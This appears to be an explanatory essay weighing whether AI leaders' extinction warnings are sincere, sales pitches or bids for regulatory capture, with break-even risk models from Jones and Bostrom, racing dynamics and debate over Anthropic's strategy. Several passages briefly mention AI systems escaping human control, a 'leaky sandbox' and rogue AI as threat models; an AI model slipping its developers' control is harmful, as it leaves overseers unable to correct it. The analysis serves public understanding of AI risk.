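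A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. People expected the world to end in fire long before anyone built nuclear weapons, but that doesn't make the weapons less dangerous. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds a common pattern in how predictions of technological doom spread, but treats their plausibility as a separate question. A belief can also be true despite a disreputable origin. Gebru and Torres may be right about where the ambition came from, but critics still have to show that AI can't become immensely powerful.

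The critique does give people reason to be careful with the evidence. If optimists and pessimists learned the same story in the same small circle, their agreement about AI's power is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view independently. Gebru and Torres's advice to build narrower systems that engineers can test could also be right even if the shared premise is true, since the case for it grows stronger the more powerful a general system might become.

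### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Lennard leaves open what the chief executives really believe. Her objection is that talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower AI development just as opposition to data centres was growing and people were pressing for bans on AI in classrooms. She finds the timing suspicious. (The separate claim that such warnings help sell AI would need different evidence.)

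In a study published in April 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of doom distract the public from AI's present problems. According to DIZH, a programme of Zurich's universities, three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain compared the effects of different portrayals of AI's risks. Participants stayed very concerned about present problems even after seeing dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

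*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". The essay argues that one worry about AI usually supports another. Some policies would address both kinds of worry. For example, requiring companies to report accidents and admit outside inspectors would help both with a leaky sandbox now and with a more dangerous system later.

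The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one kind of harm, but much weaker evidence about legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time and space and may have to choose between harms. Lennard's complaint was mainly about executives, who can use a distant danger to change the subject even when their listeners still care about the present one.

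## Whether extinction warnings work as advertising

Critics who call extinction warnings a sales pitch may mean that the advertising is deliberate or that it is accidental. In *deliberate advertising*, the heads of AI companies warn in order to sell, and would say much less about extinction if it did not bring in customers and investors. The advertising is *accidental* if they warn because they are worried and the warnings happen to help sales. There is little point in checking whether a leader's probabilities are consistent if his advertising is deliberate, because he isn't reporting what he believes. A leader whose advertising is accidental still has to reconcile his warnings with his promises.

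Both versions assume that an AI system able to kill everyone would have to be extremely capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic can produce criti-hype without selling anything, by believing a company's boasts and condemning it for being so powerful. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* gives the example of the backlash against social media, during which Joseph Bernstein argued that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch. A website that can change how people vote would presumably appeal to advertisers.

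After ChatGPT appeared, critics used the idea against the companies themselves. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times, quoted in Techdirt, thought OpenAI wanted people to talk about doom and didn't need to worry about scaring off customers, because it was selling "fearsome power". Marx (September 2026) similarly argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors.

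Other critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) is, despite its title, closer to the view that the warnings work as advertising by accident, since he doesn't doubt that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger means what he says about extinction.

If AI companies warn of extinction in order to sell their products, their strategy is unusual. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that the heads of several American cigarette companies met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to keep asking for more research into smoking. Other industries later copied them, casting doubt on the harm their own products did. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies defend themselves against regulation differently, by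 talking constantly about future risks. That is possible, but the tobacco companies left a long record of their strategy, and the claim about AI companies needs its own evidence.

### Who warns

If extinction warnings sell AI, the companies with the most AI to sell should be the ones issuing them. Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, checked this by collecting statements about extinction from the heads of the largest technology companies. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology companies.

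| Person | Position on extinction by December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | Had warned of it for over a decade |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI showing up |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid (2016); the next year's systems would not pose such risks (2024) |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman | "Overhyped" (2018) |
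| Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive | Praised AI's benefits and did not mention extinction |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Had never worried, and compared AI to a microwave oven |
| Tim Cook, Apple | Called for regulation but did not answer the question |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | People might lose control of AI, though he may have meant disinformation |
| C. C. Wei, TSMC | No public statement that Lovely could find |

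Only Musk had said plainly that AI could end humanity. Lovely describes the others as generally dismissive, which is slightly too strong, since four dismissed the danger, three said nothing about it and Pichai was ambiguous. But none of them used extinction to sell AI. Nvidia's chief executive thought AI no more worrying than a kitchen appliance, while the company's value rose about eightfold in two years, to $3.4 trillion.

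Zuckerberg apparently thought warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by rushing into AI.

The contrast between Musk and the rest has faded since 2024. Pichai has since called the underlying risk "pretty high", and Suleyman has raised the problem of containment while at Microsoft. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, still says he isn't worried, so it is possible to raise a lot of money for AI without frightening people.

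Lovely's argument has a gap. Microsoft and Apple already had customers and could lose a great deal from regulation, while OpenAI and Anthropic began with little revenue and needed to convince investors that they were building something enormous. Talk of extinction might therefore have helped the start-ups raise money, even if it would have been a bad pitch for the larger companies. The survey is strong evidence against a conspiracy among the largest companies, but weaker evidence about Altman and Amodei. Lovely's better evidence about those two is that both sounded more optimistic as their companies grew and needed far more money.

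People with nothing to sell also warn about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI, and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

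Alexander concludes that the advertising story is "clearly false". The evidence shows that independent researchers with no AI to sell share the fear, but a chief executive could still use it as advertising. The evidence also doesn't count against the accidental version, which accepts that the fear is real.

### When they warn

In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode predicted that talk of doom would get louder before OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company went public. Events in autumn 2026 fit his prediction. Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September, and Serazio notes that by early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were hoping for trillion-dollar stock-market listings.

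But companies that raise money constantly will produce many such coincidences. If a company raises money every eight months, and a critic suspects any warning made within three months before or after a deal, then six months in every eight are suspicious, and 75% of warnings would look like sales pitches even if their dates were chosen at random. Showing that warnings cluster around fundraising would require listing all the warnings and deals and finding a share well above 75%, which nobody seems to have done.

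Individual cases provide conflicting evidence. Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us" 11 days before Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. In September 2024 he published "The Intelligence Age", an essay that, as Lovely notes, does not mention extinction. Nine days later, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. If the timing shows that the warning was a pitch, it shows the same about the essay, which was entirely optimistic.

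The warnings of September 2026 had causes besides the planned listings. Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei spoke, and *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that there had been alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks.

Musk and Altman gave their first warnings before either had an AI company, and Alexander found a record of Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. They clearly did not invent the fear to sell a chatbot, but it may still have been commercially useful to them. Seymour points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, so it helped to create a company before there was a product. A person can also hold a belief sincerely for years and then express it more forcefully once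 doing so is profitable.

### What happened to share prices

If warnings work as accidental advertising, they should make people buy or invest. Investors had their first chance to respond to Amodei's call on Monday 14 September. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 0.6%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Chipmakers fell further, with Nvidia down 3.4% and Micron down 5.3%. But that morning Alphabet, which owns Google, was up almost 2%, and Microsoft and Meta were also up.

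Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Nvidia earns its money when other companies build data centres. If AI progress slows, Google and Microsoft can stop building and keep the profits from the data centres they already have. On this account, investors paid more for Google because they expected it to spend less, not because AI had turned out to be frighteningly powerful.

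This is a weak test. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet on the stock market, so there was no share price to show whether the warnings had made them more attractive to investors. Investors were responding to a proposed slowdown as well as to the danger, and a warning alone might have had a different effect. They were also worried that day about oil, which had climbed above $108 a barrel, and the interest rate on ten-year American government debt, which had touched 5%. At most, the fall in chip shares suggests that warnings can cost the industry money when leaders also propose a remedy.

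### What the public made of it

Americans seem to have accepted the warning but distrust the people who gave it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 47% wanted American AI companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow.

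It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. In August, before the September alarm, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reported record scepticism about AI in a Pew Research Center survey. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed since March. So the alarm does not appear to have made people much more hostile to AI in everyday life, but it did not win them over either.

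In mid-2026, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* described founders who had told the public for years that AI might replace people "or worse", and who were baffled when people believed them. If the warnings were a campaign to make the public like AI, it failed. They could still have been deliberate advertising, because companies often pay for advertisements that fail. The intended audience may also have been a few hundred investors, too few to noticeably affect a national poll.

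AI companies' paid advertisements are a better guide than their extinction warnings to what they think sells to the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and helping people run businesses. Other commercials offered help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. If a company thought warnings of extinction sold chatbots, it could hint at the danger in its commercials.

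### Rules that shut out rivals

A related charge is that AI leaders warn because they want strict regulation. In **regulatory capture**, companies get rules that serve them at the public's expense, for example by making it harder for competitors to enter the market. If a licence to train large models cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $60 million would spend about 83%. The large company might welcome the licence even if it did nothing for safety.

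Alexander considers this the most popular of the cynical explanations, and LeCun is one of its loudest supporters. The best evidence for it is that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 to license the developers of the largest models, when OpenAI was ahead of nearly everyone.

As evidence on the other side, Lovely notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on AI developers and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Their opposition shows that the companies don't want every strict rule they can get. But the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest developers and spared most start-ups. A company that wanted regulation to shut out smaller rivals would therefore have opposed it too.

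The slowdown that Amodei proposed in 2026 is harder for the critics to explain. The analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up, and he noted that China was not slowing. Leaders who wanted to shut out rivals would be unlikely to give them that chance. But a rule that held every company to the same pace could keep the leaders in front. Critics of capture should therefore look at the details of a proposed rule, especially who would bear the cost. Even a rule that favours large companies may be a good one, just as medical licences protect doctors from competition but also protect patients from unqualified practitioners.

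### Profit, sincerity and truth

A warning can be both profitable and sincere. A locksmith who says burglaries are rising will sell more locks if people believe her, but she may be saying it because she has read the crime figures.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70% chance that a certain chief executive is truly worried about extinction. The investor also thinks that a worried executive would warn in public 80% of the time, and an unworried one 40% of the time. If the executive does warn, the investor should raise the 70% to 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%. But if warnings are so profitable that an unworried executive would also give them 80% of the time, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 70%. A warning would be evidence of insincerity only if unworried executives were more likely to warn than worried ones.

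Actions are more informative when an unworried person would be unlikely to take them. Hardly anyone would risk $2 million in shares, as Kokotajlo did, to spread a fear they didn't have. Such an act is a **costly signal**, which supports a claim because someone who didn't believe it would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. A chief executive gives up very little by writing an essay or giving an interview.

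Sincerity, in turn, is poor evidence that the warning is true. People who already expect AI to be immensely powerful are more likely to found AI companies, so we should expect the leaders of those companies to believe this whether or not it is true. It is also flattering to believe that your work will decide humanity's fate, and people can sincerely come to hold flattering beliefs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) separates Coxon's sincerity from the truth of his warning. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and treats him as a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. LeCun and Hinton are presumably equally sincere, but they disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

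## Whether building the technology fits the warnings

Even a sincere warning does not explain why a leader keeps building AI. Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Musk has reportedly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20%, yet both run companies that train some of the most capable models. Continuing to build AI makes sense if the benefits are large enough to justify the risk, or if the risk would be greater without their companies. A leader can give both justifications, but they need different evidence.

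### The break-even risk

Suppose that the only choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. We can score a future in which everyone dies as 0, life as it is today as 1, and the good outcome as 1 + *g*, where *g* is the improvement on life today. If the risk of death is *r*, building has an average score of (1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*), while never building scores 1. Building is better if

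(1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*) > 1, which means *r* < *g* / (1 + *g*)

If the good outcome is 25% better than life today, *g* is 0.25 and the break-even risk is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. If the good outcome is four times as good as life today, *g* is 3 and the break-even risk is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Someone who accepts a 25% risk of death has to think the good outcome is at least a third better than life today.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because these scores measure which gambles a person would take, even though a world without cancer or poverty surely seems a third better than this one. Someone whose *g* is 3 would be just willing to swallow a pill with a 75% chance of killing her and a 25% chance of taking her to utopia. Hardly anyone with a tolerable life would do that. Anyone who would refuse the pill even at a 25% chance of death has a *g* below one-third, no matter how good she thinks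 utopia sounds.

A builder can justify almost any risk by claiming a large enough *g*, so the formula is a weak test without outside evidence of what people would risk for a better life.

### What risk is faster growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, looked for that evidence in the value people put on avoiding small risks of death. He had been watching developers such as Altman both cheer for AI and warn about it, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from a typical American estimate that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so people value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in it.

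In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. At first, people value their lives at six times their consumption, so a 1% chance of death is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so using the AI is worthwhile. But people value their lives more as they get richer, so the same risk becomes equivalent to losing a larger share of consumption each year. They should stop using the AI when that share reaches 10%.

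How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

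Jones says he made up the 1% annual risk, and his results are very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, it costs 12% of consumption from the start, more than the 10% gain, so nobody should use the AI at all.

His second model is closer to the break-even formula. In it, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The alternative is a future with 2% growth and an average lifespan of 100 years. Jones calculated the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for several kinds of benefit, including a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

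| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of all the wellbeing that consumption can ever provide, so even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh. Gaining that seventh would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%, if people would otherwise stay as they are. Ordinary growth would bring them half of that gain anyway, so infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. In the break-even formula, its *g* is only about 0.08.

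Longer lives make much more difference, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones argues that extinction and ordinary mortality both take away years of life, so a fall in one can directly make up for a rise in the other. If AI doubles lifespan as well as speeding up growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Whether the leaders' actions make sense therefore depends partly on what they promise. Musk's promise of a universal high income is about goods and services. If people's risk aversion is 2 or 3, no quantity of goods would justify even a 10% chance of extinction, the bottom of the range Cruz attributed to Musk. Amodei's promises are mostly medical, and the 150-year lifespan he suggested is about twice today's. If his 25% referred entirely to extinction, it would fall just below Jones's limits of 26.5% and 29%. It probably covers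 lesser disasters too, which would put his estimate of extinction risk further below those limits.

But he passes the test only if the cures arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected rapid progress to lengthen lives by about 12%. With that increase, 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of only about 10%.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would count as a greater loss. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. As he acknowledges, many people think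 extinction is worse than that, and they should accept less risk than his table allows.

### What risk is a longer life worth?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached much higher limits by focusing on length of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligence with Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

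He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. Building now gives them more expected years than never building if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This is the break-even formula with *g* measured in years. Since 1,400 is 35 times 40, *g* is 34. If superintelligence added only 20 years, *g* would be 0.5 and the limit would be 33%.

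The 97% figure depends on two contestable assumptions. One is that a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as her first. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although doubling it makes *g* equal to 1 and the break-even risk exactly 50%. He later allows for some decline in the value of extra years, which favors waiting longer in many cases, but he thinks this does not radically change the results.

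Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. On that assumption, the harm of extinction is the remaining years that eight billion people would lose, and the loss of every later generation adds nothing to it. He left the perspective that includes future people for later work, and notes that he had shown in 2003 that very long delays could be best if future people count and waiting makes extinction less likely. A leader who says that the future of humanity is at stake can't rely on the 97% figure, because it leaves out most of that future.

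### The option of waiting

Even if building the technology now is better than never building it, waiting until it is safer may be better still. Suppose life today is worth 1, the good outcome is worth 1.25, and catastrophe is worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, building now is worth 0.85 × 1.25, or about 1.06, which is better than never building. If five years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%, building then would be worth about 1.19. Waiting is therefore better unless the five-year delay loses more value than the difference of 0.13.

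Waiting does have a downside. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Amodei feels this personally. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors could then cure about half the time, and that three or four years later they could cure roughly 95% of cases.

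But the 62 million people who die each year are slightly less than 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. For someone who puts that risk at 25%, a year of safety work would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it.

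In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculated the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. The table shows some of his results before he adjusts for people's preference for having benefits sooner.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Build now | Build now |
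| 10% | Build now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

All these risks are far below 97%, so building now would always be better than never building, but waiting first is often better still. If the starting risk is 20% and safety work halves it each year, waiting 2.6 years lowers it to about 3.4%. In Bostrom's model, about 6% of people die of other causes during that wait. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, about three times the actual rate, so short delays would probably lead to fewer deaths than he suggests.

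The best time to pause may be near the end of development. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards a highly capable system and being ready to pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he does not present it as a policy recommendation. A badly designed pause could, for example, push development into secret military projects or lead to a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended.

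Money, like time, can reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk was justified in most of the cases he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, added pauses in AI development to Jones's earlier model. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

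A leader who wants to justify building quickly therefore has to explain why waiting would not help. Leaders usually answer that a single company can't make the rest of the world wait.

### "Others will build it anyway"

When Amodei defends Anthropic, he assumes that rivals would continue without it. If that is true, a lab only has to show that it lowers the total risk, not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Working at such a lab can then be right even if developing the technology is a terrible idea, just as a doctor can work in an army without approving of the war.

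The argument becomes less reassuring when every founder uses it. Suppose one lab is building superintelligence and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A second founder starts a lab because she believes her safety research would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. But her arrival makes the first lab hurry and cut its testing, which adds 5 points. Two more founders then reason the same way, with the same effect.

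| New lab | Risk before it enters | What its founder expects | Risk after rivals respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Third | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| Fourth | 16% | 14% | 19% |

Each founder was right about the safety research but wrong about the total risk, because each assumed that the other labs would not change their pace. The risk has almost doubled. But if one of the four labs now closed and the others kept their current pace, the world would lose its safety research and the risk would rise to 21%. So a lab can have a good reason to stay in a race that it should not have joined. If all four labs returned to the original pace and kept their safety research, the risk would be 4%.

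These numbers are invented, but the history looks somewhat similar. OpenAI began as a competitor to DeepMind. Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that he told an interviewer safety work fails if a company's leaders are not sincere and trustworthy. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, then started xAI. We can't tell how fast AI would have developed without the newer companies, but each one gave the other companies another rival to worry about.

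Musk's stated reason for building AI is weaker than the argument that a careful lab lowers the risk. In June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI, but had realised that it was happening with or without him and would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, and had partly come to terms with the chance that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. If his company makes no difference to the risk, this is a coherent reason for Musk to build AI, but it gives nobody else a reason to want him to do so.

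Racing also makes sense only if the race is worth winning. Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that racing isn't necessarily in people's interest just because they are doing it. She imagines cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by being first. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that a careful company should try to beat a careless one, but only if it knows how to align AI, which nobody did when the essay was written.

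A leader whose only reason to go fast is competition should welcome an enforceable slowdown that binds everyone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. That request is coherent for people who believe they are trapped in a race.

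### Amodei and the "cosmic dice"

Amodei defends Anthropic at more length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He published the essay on 30 November and disclosed in it that Anthropic had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Whether a terrorist can misuse a model depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

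He is surely right that the risk is not fixed, and this is a good reply to anyone who thinks the break-even formula settles the matter. But it doesn't lower his 25% estimate, which should already account for the choices he expects people to make. Suppose he thought the risk was 2% with the right choices and 40% with the wrong ones. His overall estimate of 25% would then imply that he gave the right choices only about a 39% chance. Rivals and governments will make most of those choices, so Anthropic can't bring the risk down to 2% just by being careful itself.

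The argument also favours going slowly, because waiting makes sense if care can reduce the chance of disaster, though not if that chance is fixed. Amodei accepts this. He writes that at this stage developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and he wants laws to limit how fast companies can use their newest models to build better ones.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on what he calls a **race to the top**, in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to match them. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei says he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Publishing safety research has a similar effect, since rivals can use it.

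Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here". A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". The founders in the example overlooked this problem, and he deserves some credit for raising it. But he doesn't estimate how large the acceleration is, and says only that he thinks Anthropic's record validates its strategy. To show that Anthropic has lowered the total risk, he would need evidence that its work has reduced risk more than the acceleration has increased it.

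Outsiders disagree about whether building the technology fits the warnings. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top on safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei accepts that a company can lead a race to the top without leading in capability, though less powerfully. The footnote weakens the case for leading in capability, but how much depends on how quickly a company's influence declines as it falls behind, which nobody has measured.

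A lead could also give Anthropic time to work on safety in the final stage, as Bostrom suggests. CA23 believes that this is Anthropic's real plan, but expects its lead to be less than a month. Bostrom suggests pauses of months to years, which a company with so short a lead could not complete unless its rivals paused too.

Amodei nevertheless opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. The last two reasons would apply even if every country agreed to stop, so Amodei does not simply wish that nobody would build AI. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

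Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland thinks Amodei relies on it too little. They disagree largely about how long alignment will take, and a leader less optimistic about that than Amodei would have trouble defending Amodei's policy.

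### The objections of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, doubt that a careful lab can help much. They don't think any team using methods like today's could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If they are right, replacing a careless lab with a careful one would not prevent the catastrophe.

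Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism applies even if Amodei's own estimate is correct. In *Making Sense of the Death Race* (2025), they compare his 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe with the standard of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's range is 10,000 to 25,000 times that limit, and far more than a bridge could be lost. They conclude that people in the industry have grown used to a level of risk that engineers in any mature field would find intolerable.

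The comparison is a little unfair, because an engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge can usually stop anyone else from building it, and people can manage without the bridge. But it shows how low a standard the break-even formula sets. Even if a bridge's benefits would exceed the expected deaths, engineers don't open it until they have made it as safe as they can at a reasonable cost.

Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the risk estimates. If contractors who had never built a bridge told you there was at most a 20% chance of running into problems, you would suspect they had picked a number large enough to sound honest and small enough not to worry you. People who start ambitious companies tend to be unusually optimistic, so a founder's estimate of the risk is more likely to be too low than too high. This optimism also matters for the argument that others will build it anyway, because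 the founder has to estimate how much her own company helps.

Their most telling objection is that the leaders have failed to raise the idea of a treaty. Someone who really believed that both racing and losing the race could be disastrous, they argue, would at least do that. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a supplement to their book, they write that even at Amodei's level of risk, people should be looking for a "third alternative" to never proceeding and charging ahead. A company that feels forced to race, they say, should be begging world leaders to end the race.

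That complaint was fair in 2025 but is weaker now. By November 2026 Amodei had called for legal limits on the speed of AI development and for coordination with China. This is a third alternative, though a milder one than Yudkowsky and Soares want. His actions therefore fit his warnings better than they did, unless he could have asked for more with a good chance of getting it.

Each side also questions whether the other is serious. In July 2025, according to Lichtenberg, Amodei called the claim that AI can't be built safely "nonsense". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares from the start-up Mechanize, makes a related complaint in its title. Whether or not that complaint is fair, it doesn't affect the objection about bridges, which uses Amodei's own number rather than a story of doom.

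### Whether anyone agreed to the gamble

Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse the builders of "gambling with everyone's life", a charge Jacob Coxon echoed when he left Anthropic. This objection can hold even if the gamble is a good one. If Frank secretly stakes his neighbour's house on a bet with excellent odds, he wrongs her even if he wins and gives her the money.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery invites the same objection. A surgeon who is sure an operation is in the patient's interest still has to ask the patient. An AI company is more like a surgeon operating on eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Their answers would differ. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while young and comfortable people can more easily wait. In Jones's models, too, poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones in exchange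 for growth.

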